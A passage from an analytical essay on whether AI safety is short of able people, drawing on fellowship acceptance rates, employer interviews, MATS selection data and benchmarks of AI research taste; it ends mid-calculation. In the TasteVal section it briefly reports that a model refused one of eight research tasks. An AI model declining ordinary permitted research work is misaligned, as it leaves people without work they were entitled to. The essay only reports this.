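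The traits can also be split across a team. Somebody who sees problems clearly but writes badly can work with a good writer, and then neither needs to be one in 100,000. This fails only if the crucial step has to happen in one person's mind, as Yudkowsky seems to think.

### Unequal results

Another argument for scarcity is based on how unequal people's achievements are. If a few scientists do most of the valuable work, a field without them will make little progress, however many other people it hires.

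In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd (2021) reviewed research on this question for the effective altruism movement. They compared the share of the total that came from the top 1% of people or companies in different lines of work.

| What the researchers measured | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Market value of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
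| Citations of scientists with long careers | about 7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 3.7% |

Scientists are hardly more unequal in the number of papers they write than cooks are in their output. Citations are distributed more unequally, but they may exaggerate the differences in ability, because researchers tend to cite papers that others have already cited.

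Much of the disagreement about scarcity is about where safety research falls within the range in this table. If its output is distributed like citations, a field that never recruited the top 1% would lose about 7% of its output and could make up for it by hiring a few more people. If it is distributed like the output of start-ups, the field would lose four fifths. Citations are a crude measure, and one rare idea could matter more than thousands of useful papers. But anyone who says that only the very best people count is assuming that safety research is more like founding companies than ordinary science, and should give reasons for that assumption.

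Even extreme inequality in research output does not show that anyone could have identified the most successful researchers in advance. Imagine 1,000 equally able researchers, each with a 1% chance of a breakthrough in the next ten years. About ten will have one, so about 1% of the researchers will be responsible for all the breakthroughs. But each of those ten still has a 1% chance of another breakthrough in the following decade, the same as everyone else, so hiring them instead of ten of their colleagues would gain nothing.

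Ability plays some part in real careers, and small differences in it can have large effects. The psychologist Jensen (1996) suggested that exceptional achievement comes from several ordinary traits multiplied together. Someone 50% better than average in four such traits would then achieve about five times as much as the average person (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1). If the traits added up instead, the same person would achieve only 1.5 times as much.

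Something similar happens when a project has many steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. With 20 steps, a person who gets each one right 90% of the time finishes 12% of projects, while someone who gets each right 95% of the time finishes 36%, three times as many. So a few people could produce most of the results without being very different from everyone else, and training that made others a little more reliable could close much of the gap.

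Success can also lead to more success, as when a famous scientist gets the best students. It is unclear when very unequal success reflects this compounding advantage and when it reflects a fair chance for skill to build up. To study this, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) compared fighter pilots, scientists competing for grants and Olympic athletes in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*.

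The evidence that success can be predicted is strongest in science. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), his summary of the review for 80,000 Hours, Todd writes that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and that early performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. He thinks that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in such a field could multiply a person's expected output several times. But after the review, Daniel and Todd were a little less confident that very large differences in predicted performance are widespread.

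The evidence is even weaker for existential risk. Olympiad problems and research mathematics are fairly similar, so it isn't surprising that success in one predicts success in the other. Yudkowsky doubts that success in mathematics predicts success in alignment, and no study has followed enough people from one to the other to find out. There is probably some connection, since much of the work uses mathematics and programming. But if the connection is only moderate, many of the best safety researchers would be people who never won a prize.

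### Few who can, or few who tried?

Nobody has yet shown how to make a superintelligent AI safe. Perhaps almost nobody is able to, but for most of the field's history very few people tried. As late as 2015, the field had at most about 30 researchers.

Suppose that 300 people have seriously attempted the hardest part of the problem and none has solved it. If one person in 100 had the ability, and everyone with the ability succeeded, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the failures make it unlikely that many more than one in 100 could do it, but they are consistent with any lower rate. In a pool of 100,000 mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, there could be 1,000 people with the ability or only one.

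Even this gives the failures too much weight, because able people sometimes fail. Generations of first-rate mathematicians failed to solve certain famous problems, and nobody concluded that they were bad at mathematics. The 300 were also not a random sample. If volunteers suit the work better than other people, the true rate is lower than their record suggests, but if the ablest people mostly stayed in physics, it is higher.

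Christiano thinks MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely, so its failure at alignment is only weak evidence that alignment is unusually hard. If he is right, it is also only weak evidence that the right kind of person is unusually rare.

Yudkowsky could reply that the field has grown a lot since 2015 and the main problem remains unsolved. He predicted in 2022 that even another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. But he also thinks the field can't recognise real progress. If that is true, we can't infer from the lack of recognised successes how many people are capable of real progress, unless we rely on his own judgement of everybody's work.

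A fairer comparison would give newcomers from other fields a year of pay, good supervision and a choice of problems. Judges from both camps would then rate their work alongside work by established researchers, without knowing who wrote what. If the newcomers did about as well, the ability can't be very rare among people like them. If the judges could not agree on which work was good, the comparison would not show how rare the ability is, but it would explain why people have disagreed about it for so long.

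Telling people that the ability is rare can keep them from trying. It put off the physicist whom a chance online conversation later won over. If 1,000 people could do the work and this message puts off nine in ten of them, only 100 will try, and counting those 100 will seem to confirm that the ability is rare.

The message also discourages people who are unsuited to the work, which saves supervisors' time and spares some people a wasted year. That would be worthwhile if able people were harder to discourage than others, but the message puts off people who doubt themselves, and some of them are able.

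## If so many people apply, what is scarce?

Many people apply despite the discouragement. Most researchers now enter AI safety through a mentored fellowship, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, as Zurek found for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the public evidence on hiring. That makes them harder to get into than Ivy League universities. Yet METR can't find enough staff, even though it pays very high salaries.

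Low acceptance rates make the number of applicants look larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship takes 30 of them. Every programme then has an acceptance rate of 3%, but if nobody takes two places, 300 of the 1,000 people get in somewhere. So we can't work out how many people the field turns away from the 3% figure unless we also know how many programmes each person applies to.

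A lack of places can't be the whole explanation either, because many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Either most applicants are unsuitable, or the people choosing would rather leave a place empty than risk admitting someone unsuitable.

### The argument over "talent gaps"

Employers complained of a shortage of talent well before the fellowships filled up. In 2015 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours urged people to worry more about "talent gaps" than funding gaps. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, the reasoning was that EA already had a lot of money, from both large donors and members who had taken well-paid jobs to donate.

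80,000 Hours then began to survey employers, starting with 16 organisations in August 2016 for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) and a larger group the next year for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). For *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), it surveyed 37 leaders, mostly at a meeting in Oakland. On a scale that went up to 4, they rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.8 and their shortage of money at 1.5. Many said they would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to have had the right junior recruit three years earlier, and more than a million for the right senior one. 80,000 Hours warned that these answers were often quick guesses.

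The leaders also chose up to six kinds of people that EA as a whole would need more of in the next five years. Government and policy experts got 23 votes, operations staff 21 and machine learning experts 19. Nobody voted for people who were extremely enthusiastic about working on existential risk, although seven wanted such people for their own organisation. So even in 2018, the leaders thought EA had enough enthusiastic people but too few with particular skills.

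Many readers understood only that the movement needed talent. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous applicant describes applying for 20 positions and getting no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Five applications reached the final stage, and the 20 together took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. To the applicant, the message seemed to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people".

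Some of those applications were in biosecurity and nuclear risk, so the difficulty of getting hired wasn't confined to AI. One health security centre interviewed the applicant and then hired nobody, and a nuclear organisation never replied. One person's bad year is weak evidence, and that same year a commenter got into an Oxford research programme that had rejected the applicant. But the applicant knew several others with similar records who had failed at least five times each.

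80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, it explained that fields lack specific skills and rarely lack talent in general. An employer who wants an unusual combination of skills will struggle to hire, and most applicants will have no chance for the same reason. A typical hiring process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire would still accept only 3% to 30%.

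Perhaps employers were paying too little, as Vipul Naik had suggested in an essay on talent constraints. 80,000 Hours thought they should consider higher salaries but pointed out that these are expensive because fairness means raising existing staff's pay too. If an organisation pays ten people $100,000 each and must offer $110,000 to attract an eleventh, matching that salary for everyone adds $100,000, so the eleventh person costs $210,000. METR's difficulties suggest that even very high pay doesn't solve the problem at the top.

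Alfrink (2019) argued in *EA is vetting-constrained* that the shortage was instead of people with the time to judge which young organisations were any good. Donors had billions of dollars, talented people were looking for work, and Alfrink guessed that 10 to 20 young organisations would have liked to use the money to hire them. One start-up had approached at least four grantmakers. Three of them deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not answered when Alfrink wrote.

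Several people with grantmaking experience replied. The manager of one fund said it had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare, so the scarce things were mentoring and people who would seek out founders. Somebody who had made grants at Open Philanthropy thought the easy cases were gone and that each remaining project took more work to check, advise and refocus. Another commenter argued that hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect, because they would all have to consult the same few senior experts. Somebody objected that venture capitalists manage without such experts by judging the founders more than the idea. That may work for a simple project, but it is harder to see how it would work for a new approach to AI alignment.

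In July 2020, *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) listed separate posts attributing the problem to poor networks, too little vetting, too little risk-taking, weak coordination and a lack of specific skills. Later evidence best supports the comment about senior experts.

### How a shortage of supervisors keeps itself going

Berthet and Bramford interviewed more than 20 people from across the existential risk field around 2018, including staff of the Oxford and Cambridge centres. They concluded that a lack of senior staff was the main thing holding the field back, and that it also held back juniors, who had nobody to mentor and coordinate them. They suspected that the problem would last no more than three years if organisations dealt with it at once.

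The problem remained around seven years later. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS, the AI safety fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They described a field with many talented junior people but too few people to supervise them, even where there was money to pay everyone.

A newcomer needs someone experienced to suggest a question of the right size, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and say when to give up on it. A senior researcher can do this for only a few people before the quality drops. An organisation whose senior staff are already stretched can't take on recruits who need much help, so it looks for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost at once. But people usually learn to do that by working under supervision for some years. The juniors it turns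 away don't get that experience, and a few years later the organisation still has too few supervisors.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors who each train three juniors at a time. A third of the juniors finish their training each year, half of those become supervisors, and ten supervisors leave. After a year the field has gained:

100 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/2 − 10 = 40 supervisors

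If cautious employers give each supervisor only one junior, the gain falls to about 7:

100 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/2 − 10 ≈ 7 supervisors

If those growth rates lasted for five years, the first field would have about 540 supervisors and the second about 140.

Neither calculation includes the number of applicants. Once the field has 300 good applicants for its 300 training posts, another 2,000 don't make it grow faster. But recruiting one experienced supervisor from outside the field would let it open three more training posts immediately.

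The sums leave out the research that someone gives up to supervise three people. An organisation that expects dangerous AI within two or three years may sensibly prefer that research, since a junior hired now might not be fully trained in time. Each organisation can therefore have good reasons to hire only experienced people, even though this leaves the field as a whole short of them.

The same lack of time explains why employers rely heavily on people they know. They told Teichman they gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong reference from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". So a fellowship is valuable partly because a known researcher watches the fellow work for several months.

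Supervision is one limit among several. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get permission to add posts. At the leading AI companies, the people who build safety measures into products need years of experience as software engineers. The companies mostly move their own engineers into those jobs, so someone fresh from a fellowship has little chance of getting one.

Teichman's report summarises impressions and gives few counts. MATS chose the organisations, and only a few of the interviews concerned governance. All the interviewees were on the hiring or funding side, and an employer would probably rather blame a lack of supervisors than its own excessive caution. MATS also depends on donors who believe the field needs more trained people. But it had little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb the juniors it trains, so that finding is easier to believe.

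### Which jobs are hard to fill?

Zurek's review, from April 2026, covers more kinds of work. It draws on about three years of public posts and documents on hiring, and on five interviews with senior operations staff. Zurek had been around AI safety for only four months and warned that much of the material came from a few sources, especially MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Where the review agrees with Teichman's interviews, it is often because Zurek relied on them.

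**Junior researchers** are the only group the field produces in large numbers. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. At the growth rates fitted to the 2025 workforce count, the field would add fewer than 300 jobs of all kinds in a year. There would be seven to nine fellows for each new job, or two to three even if the count misses two thirds of the jobs.

The real competition is probably milder, because people leave their jobs, some fellows go back to a degree, and anyone who does two fellowships in a year counts twice. People who finish a part-time fellowship also may not want a full-time job yet. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* distinguishes part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones and a more elite tier above those.

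Earlier fellows did much better than one in seven. Zurek cites a MATS figure that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which draws on more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, suggests a similar share. That share may be too high, because people who have left a field are less likely to list a fellowship in it. Clay also found that over 10% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship, including nearly a third of those from the ERA and Talos programmes. They were still in the field but did not yet have a lasting job. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed this year, they would need 1,600 jobs, more than the entire workforce in the 2025 count.

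Senior researchers are scarce for the reasons Teichman's interviewees gave. Research managers, who help others plan and finish projects, are especially hard to find. Zurek says a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If so, the field could ease its worst shortage without finding more of the rare geniuses Yudkowsky has in mind. Someone who has run a laboratory or an engineering team elsewhere may already have most of the skills needed.

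Information security is similar. AI companies asked for it in nearly half of their jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board, but few AI safety programmes teach it. Many people already do this work for banks and governments. Zurek was unsure how long the demand would last, because AI models are becoming so good at finding security flaws.

**Policy staff** have 15 to 20 fellowships of their own, and Zurek guesses that several hundred people finish these each year. At least a few of the programmes didn't fill their places. Employers seem to want people who understand both the technology and the government, or who have long experience of politics. The people Teichman interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a rule gets made, and that they can't learn it all from books. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a home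 in Washington or Brussels, so even a strong applicant who has done well in a fellowship may be ineligible. Zurek found almost no recent public information on what policy organisations need and was less sure about this kind of work than about any other.

**Operations staff** handle things like contracts, budgets and recruitment. In a 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, leaders mentioned them more than any other group when asked about their own organisations and EA as a whole, and they are still among the hardest people to hire. Zurek heard that many such openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfy the employer. Organisations want experienced people who care about the mission, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced professionals with no particular interest in AI risk. Failing to fill these roles can be a large loss, because a good head of operations may make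 it possible to hire several more researchers.

Field-builders, who run programmes such as courses and fellowships, need many of the same skills. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced candidates outside AI safety. A commenter found this astounding, given that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, has about 4 million members and a chapter in every state, and that the labour movement and many others have also spent decades organising people. Zurek agreed that such people exist but said employers have no obvious place to look for them.

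**Grantmakers** in AI safety number only 30 to 60 worldwide, according to an estimate Zurek cites from Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker. Together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they pass up promising projects because they have no time to look at them. Alfrink described much the same problem in 2019. The shortage of grantmakers also limits hiring, because an organisation can't offer anyone a job if nobody reads its grant application.

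It is less clear how experienced a grantmaker has to be. 80,000 Hours thinks the job usually requires detailed knowledge of a field, but Hazell started at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school. A grantmaker told Zurek that taking an experienced researcher away from research often loses more than it gains. That is plausible, though Zurek notes that this person had also entered grantmaking early.

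**Founders and leaders** may also be scarce, but there is little evidence. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader, but found no incubator that reported a lack of promising founders. The shortage could be invisible from outside, because a researcher may take over out of duty when a director leaves and no good replacement applies. That fills the vacancy but leaves the field with one fewer researcher.

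MATS (2026) has responded by adding a track for founders and field-builders and another for biosecurity. It is also moving to three rounds of fellowships a year. The founders could create jobs for other people, but the extra rounds will produce more junior researchers who need jobs.

### What happens when AI does the junior work?

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to make the imbalance worse. Some teams at leading AI companies said the way they worked had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards having AI agents write entire features. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

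The interviewees predicted that demand for juniors who carry out other people's technical plans would fall over the next two to five years. They expected more demand for strategic judgement, skill with people and "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to try next. At the time, most employers wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments on somebody else's agenda, but a majority of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

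Less than a year later, one part of research taste looked much less secure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one specialised chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two attempted each of the eight tasks.

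Claude Opus 5.5 attempted seven of the tasks and refused the other. On average it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $282, while an expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary. The best models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, just after the MATS interviews took place.

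All the tasks had a clear score that was quick to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was only about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The strongest humans measured the random variation first and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

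Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and it found none with a part that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had no such part either, so these results are no evidence that people have an advantage over the models in producing original ideas.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of problems by asking which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Other researchers agreed with them about 77% of the time.

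The human lead is less clear than it looks because the benchmark includes only comparisons on which researchers felt confident after discussion and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. The models may be poor judges of safety proposals, but before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguished taste in research where results are easy to check from taste in research where they are hard to check. Yudkowsky's doubts about mathematicians rest on much the same distinction.

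The interviewees were probably right that AI would reduce the need for people who only carry out plans. They were too confident if they thought every kind of judgement would stay scarce. AI may soon make it easy to decide how to reach a known target, but people still seem to be needed to choose which target matters for safety, and employers have trouble recognising who is good at that.

This is mostly bad news for newcomers. A senior researcher who can direct a team of AI agents has less reason to spend hours each week on a novice, and the agents now do the tasks that novices used to learn from. AI may also take over some of the teaching, so that each supervisor could manage more juniors, but nobody in the interviews reported that this had happened.

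### Where more exposure would help

Exposing more students to the field would mainly add applicants for fellowships and junior research jobs. It could even reduce the number of people the field trains. If 1,000 more people apply and a senior researcher spends ten minutes on each application, the reviews take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work that could have gone into supervision. Together, the applicants spend far more time than that, and some will end up as bitter as the German applicant did.

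One good argument for attracting more applicants anyway is that if a few researchers each contribute many times as much as the others, a larger pool is more likely to include one of them. Replacing an average fellow with an exceptional one needs no extra supervisor. This works only if reviewers can identify the exceptional applicants. The benefits also take time, because a student who hears about the problem today may need years of training before supervising anyone.

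Telling experienced people about the problem looks much more useful. Research managers, security engineers, heads of operations and former officials already have skills that the field would take years to teach. Many of them have surely heard that AI might be dangerous, but they may not know that anyone would pay them to work on it. Some would still need months to learn how the field works, and employers would have to recognise experience gained elsewhere. Some programmes help senior professionals switch careers, though Zurek thinks they don't yet work on a large enough scale.

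New grantmakers and founders are harder to produce this way, since they usually need to know the field well before they can judge a project or start one. Persuading people already in the field to change roles could supply some of them sooner, but every senior researcher who moves to grantmaking leaves a few juniors without a supervisor. Publicity would not help organisations that have supervisors but no permission to hire.

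Biosecurity and nuclear risk may need something different from AI safety, which has grown unusually fast and has an unusually young workforce. A government laboratory with plenty of senior virologists who can supervise, but a frozen budget, would gain little from a campaign to recruit students or a search for experienced managers.

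## Can selection recognise able people?

Beth Barnes now struggles to find people good enough for METR, but employers doubted her for years. None of the big technology companies where she sought internships interviewed her. One AI laboratory declined to extend her contract and offered her a very junior operations job instead. Twice, a manager chose not to keep working with her. She describes this in an appendix to LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). LawrenceC also became a safety researcher, after two rejections from OpenAI and a warning from a workshop organiser that their mathematics was probably not good enough.

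Barnes and LawrenceC kept trying, but LawrenceC had met a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS and another programme rejected them. In the workforce model, a mistaken rejection lowers the last factor, the share of people selected and absorbed. The employer sees only another applicant below the bar. If this happens often, the field loses able people who have found it and want to join, and those who rejected them conclude that ability is scarce.

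### Who gets into MATS?

MATS is the largest AI safety research fellowship and one of the more open about its results. In summer 2022, its first round with open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, gave these figures in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

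The best evidence on how well MATS chooses fellows is an analysis of five rounds of applications, dated 10 May 2026 and apparently by MATS (2026). It is unsigned and isn't on the fellowship's website. It looks like an internal working document produced with an AI assistant, since it lists bugs in the code, mentions a "project memory" and sometimes contradicts itself. But it uses records that only MATS should have, and its totals of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors match MATS's *Summer 2026* page. The numbers seem worth using, though some of the conclusions need checking.

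One part, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, follows the people who applied for summer 2026:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors' teams | 804 |
| Had a test or interview, or a team's ranking | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one team | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

That is an acceptance rate of 5.7%, so the long fall may have stopped, unless MATS counted applications differently in 2025.

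An AI model ran the first screen and then scored the applications that passed. In the largest track, for experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35% for programming and mathematics, and 15% for soft skills. This scoring stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage. Of the 189 people whom some team wanted, 63 went on a waiting list because there were too few places, which is a failure to absorb able people rather than to recognise them. Any people whom the process misjudged would be among the other 2,014 who were turned down.

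### What a fairly good test would miss

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and the selectors' scores correlate at 0.5 with the applicants' true ability. If scores and ability both follow a bell curve, only about 24 of the 100 most able applicants get in.

| Correlation between score and ability | How many of the 100 ablest get in |
|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 5 |
| 0.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
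| 0.7 | 39 |

If selectors' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the selectors admit about five times as many of the ablest applicants as a lottery would. The average person they admit is abler than about 85% of the applicants, so the mentors may be quite happy with their fellows, but they never meet the 76 of the 100 ablest applicants who were rejected.

Research on hiring suggests that a correlation of 0.5 is a generous assumption for any single method. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) combined decades of studies that compared people's scores with their later performance at work. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had the highest correlation, at about 0.42. The figure was 0.33 for samples of real work, 0.31 for intelligence tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. A selector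 who relied on a typical structured interview would find about 20 of the 100 ablest applicants. Combining several methods, as MATS does, should find more, but the studies mostly concern ordinary jobs, where good performance is easier to recognise than in research.

One senior safety researcher checked their own judgement for LawrenceC's post. They listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had seemed at the time and seemed now. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point (the standard deviation was 1.37), a large change given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, and a single meeting reveals less than a full application.

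Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, had a better experience. They couldn't think of anyone admitted with a rating in the bottom tenth who had then performed in the top tenth. But a course of about 15 people has only one or two in its bottom tenth, and this rater, too, couldn't see how rejected applicants would have done.

Applicants rejected by one programme can apply to others. If each of five programmes gave a very able person a 24% chance, and the programmes' mistakes were independent, that person would get into at least one about 75% of the time (1 − 0.76^5). The true figure must be lower, because the same thin CV or nervousness in interviews will hurt an applicant at every programme. Applying repeatedly also helps only people who are willing to do it five times.

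### Why data on successful applicants mislead

MATS used to give applicants CodeSignal's standard coding test. Across three rounds, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. But among those who became fellows, the scores did not predict how highly their mentors rated them. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

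A selection test can be useful even if its scores don't predict how well the people it selected will perform. A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* illustrates this with basketball. Among professional players, height has little to do with pay, but teams are still right to prefer tall people. Nearly everyone in the league is tall, and a short player who got there must be exceptional in some other way.

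In the example with 2,000 applicants, the first of these effects alone would reduce the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.21 among the 100 people admitted, because they all have high scores. The scores would account for 25% of the variation in ability among applicants, but only about 4% among those admitted.

The Yale group found that its interview scores did not predict which students became deeply involved. It interviewed only 22 to 40 students in each round and admitted about 15 in at least some rounds, so the true correlation for one round could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.37 to 0.69. The following autumn, the organisers admitted everyone they interviewed, which at least lets them compare high and low scorers properly. Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues found in *A Critical Disconnect* that application data hardly predicted how new emergency medicine doctors performed, but they too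 could only study doctors whom the hospitals had already chosen.

But narrowing alone probably can't explain the MATS result. The three groups of fellows combined give a correlation of about −0.09, which would be unlikely to occur by chance if the true correlation were above about 0.06. Coding scores were also only one part of the decision, so the fellows' scores should have varied more than in the example, making a good test's predictive value easier to see. The basketball commenter's second effect may have helped to hide that value, since fellows with weak coding scores usually got in because of some other strength. So the test is probably a poor way to pick the best fellows, but it could still identify applicants who can hardly program.

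*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also reports how well the rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings. Coding scores, education, reviewers' marks and similar information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive rounds. The document summarises this as "less than 25%", but two of the three figures are higher. The 8% round had no marks from central reviewers, so it was not a fair test of the later process.

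Each round had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data. Nine columns of random numbers would, on average, account for about 14% of the variation among 67 people, so the 34% and 26% look too high as measures of how well applications predict ratings among fellows. But the narrowing makes them too low as measures of how well applications separate good applicants from bad ones in the whole pool. We can't tell which error is bigger.

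Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability. Mentors scored fellows on research skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but in each round a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four scores. This is probably a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work also gives generous marks for the rest, though some fellows may be good at everything. A bad project or a busy mentor could also lower a fellow's ratings. If ratings had a correlation of only 0.7 with true performance, the correlation of 0.21 in the example would shrink again, to about 0.15, and a group of 60 fellows would usually be too small to detect it.

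The analysis seems right to conclude that MATS can hope to identify the applicants least likely to succeed, but that ranking those near the top is largely guesswork. It also concludes, from the steadiness of mentors' ratings from round to round, that the quality of fellows depends more on who applies than on how MATS scores them. This does not follow, because the ratings would be just as steady if MATS kept missing three quarters of its most able applicants.

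### Have the fellows got better or worse?

In late 2025, Kidd wrote in the comments on his post about founders that the bar at MATS had risen with every round for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, was astonished. He thought it obvious that the typical participant had been getting worse for several rounds. He said that by the end of a round, half of the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He conceded that they might be better machine-learning researchers.

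Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, coding scores and participants' later jobs had all consistently improved. He thought, from his own experience, that the claim about half the participants was wrong. He agreed that fellows now probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, but he saw this as an improvement.

Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides skill at machine learning. Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". So they disagree more about which abilities matter than about the fellows. Kidd chooses people for mentors who need someone to run experiments well. Habryka wants people who could decide what the field should work on, and he worries that fellows who don't care much about extinction will follow the best-paid jobs.

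The acceptance rate, which Kidd also cited, can't show whether selection recognises able people. If a fellowship becomes famous and 1,000 hopeless candidates apply, the rate falls but the fellows stay the same. Habryka argued that popularity makes selection harder, because a fellowship that leads to prestigious, highly paid jobs attracts people who are good at looking like the candidates its selectors want.

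The 2026 analysis does not clearly support Kidd's argument. Over four rounds, including one that finished shortly before he made the argument, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, with no clear rise. Ratings may have risen in earlier rounds, though, or mentors may have raised their standards as the field advanced. Rising coding scores are also weak evidence, because they had little to do with mentors' ratings.

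Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission in all three rounds (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This pattern would appear even if coding skill and commitment were unrelated among applicants. A fellowship that admits people who are either excellent programmers or deeply committed will admit few who are neither, so its programmers will seem less committed than the rest. The correlations therefore don't prove that MATS was trading one for the other, though Habryka might see them that way.

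A participant in both the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had gone down slightly. They recalled more people in the fourth who impressed them a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. If early rounds were that uneven, the average could have risen while the number of outstanding people fell, so both men could have noticed a real change. Another commenter thought the first rounds had drawn on people who had cared about AI safety for years, most of whom had already applied by the time the programme grew.

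MATS now checks for something close to what Habryka values. Applicants for summer 2026 had to rank AI risks by importance, and *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how MATS scored each list by its closeness to a reference order. The check is easy to run and, according to the analysis, effective as a screen. But it can favour people who have learned the expected order, and applicants don't have to explain how AI could cause extinction. Habryka offered to bet on how some of the organisations Kidd had praised would look in five years, as judged by a trusted panel. A similar panel could compare the work of people from early and late rounds without knowing which round anyone came from.

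### The value of knowing someone

Employers in the field trust a colleague's word about a candidate more than almost anything else, and the MATS data suggest that such a reference also helps with admission. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 250 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 named a referee at an AI safety organisation. A mentor's team ranked 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of the others. Part of that gap must reflect real differences between the applicants, since people with such referees have often already done some research in the field. Most of the people ranked, 140 of 189, had no such referee.

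*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows in the previous round by type of referee. The 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. Knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve the prediction once reviewers' marks were included. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for those without one, even though people with such a referee were more likely to be ranked in summer 2026. The groups are small, but the lower ratings are consistent with the complaint that professors praise all their students.

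A reference can be perfectly honest and still put outsiders at a disadvantage. Suppose two applicants are equally brilliant, both two standard deviations above the average applicant. For one of them, the selectors have only an application form, whose correlation with ability is 0.5. For the other they have a trusted colleague's account as well, which raises the correlation to 0.8. A sensible selector who is unsure about someone guesses closer to the average, so on average the two applicants will seem to be this far above it:

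application form only: 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 standard deviations

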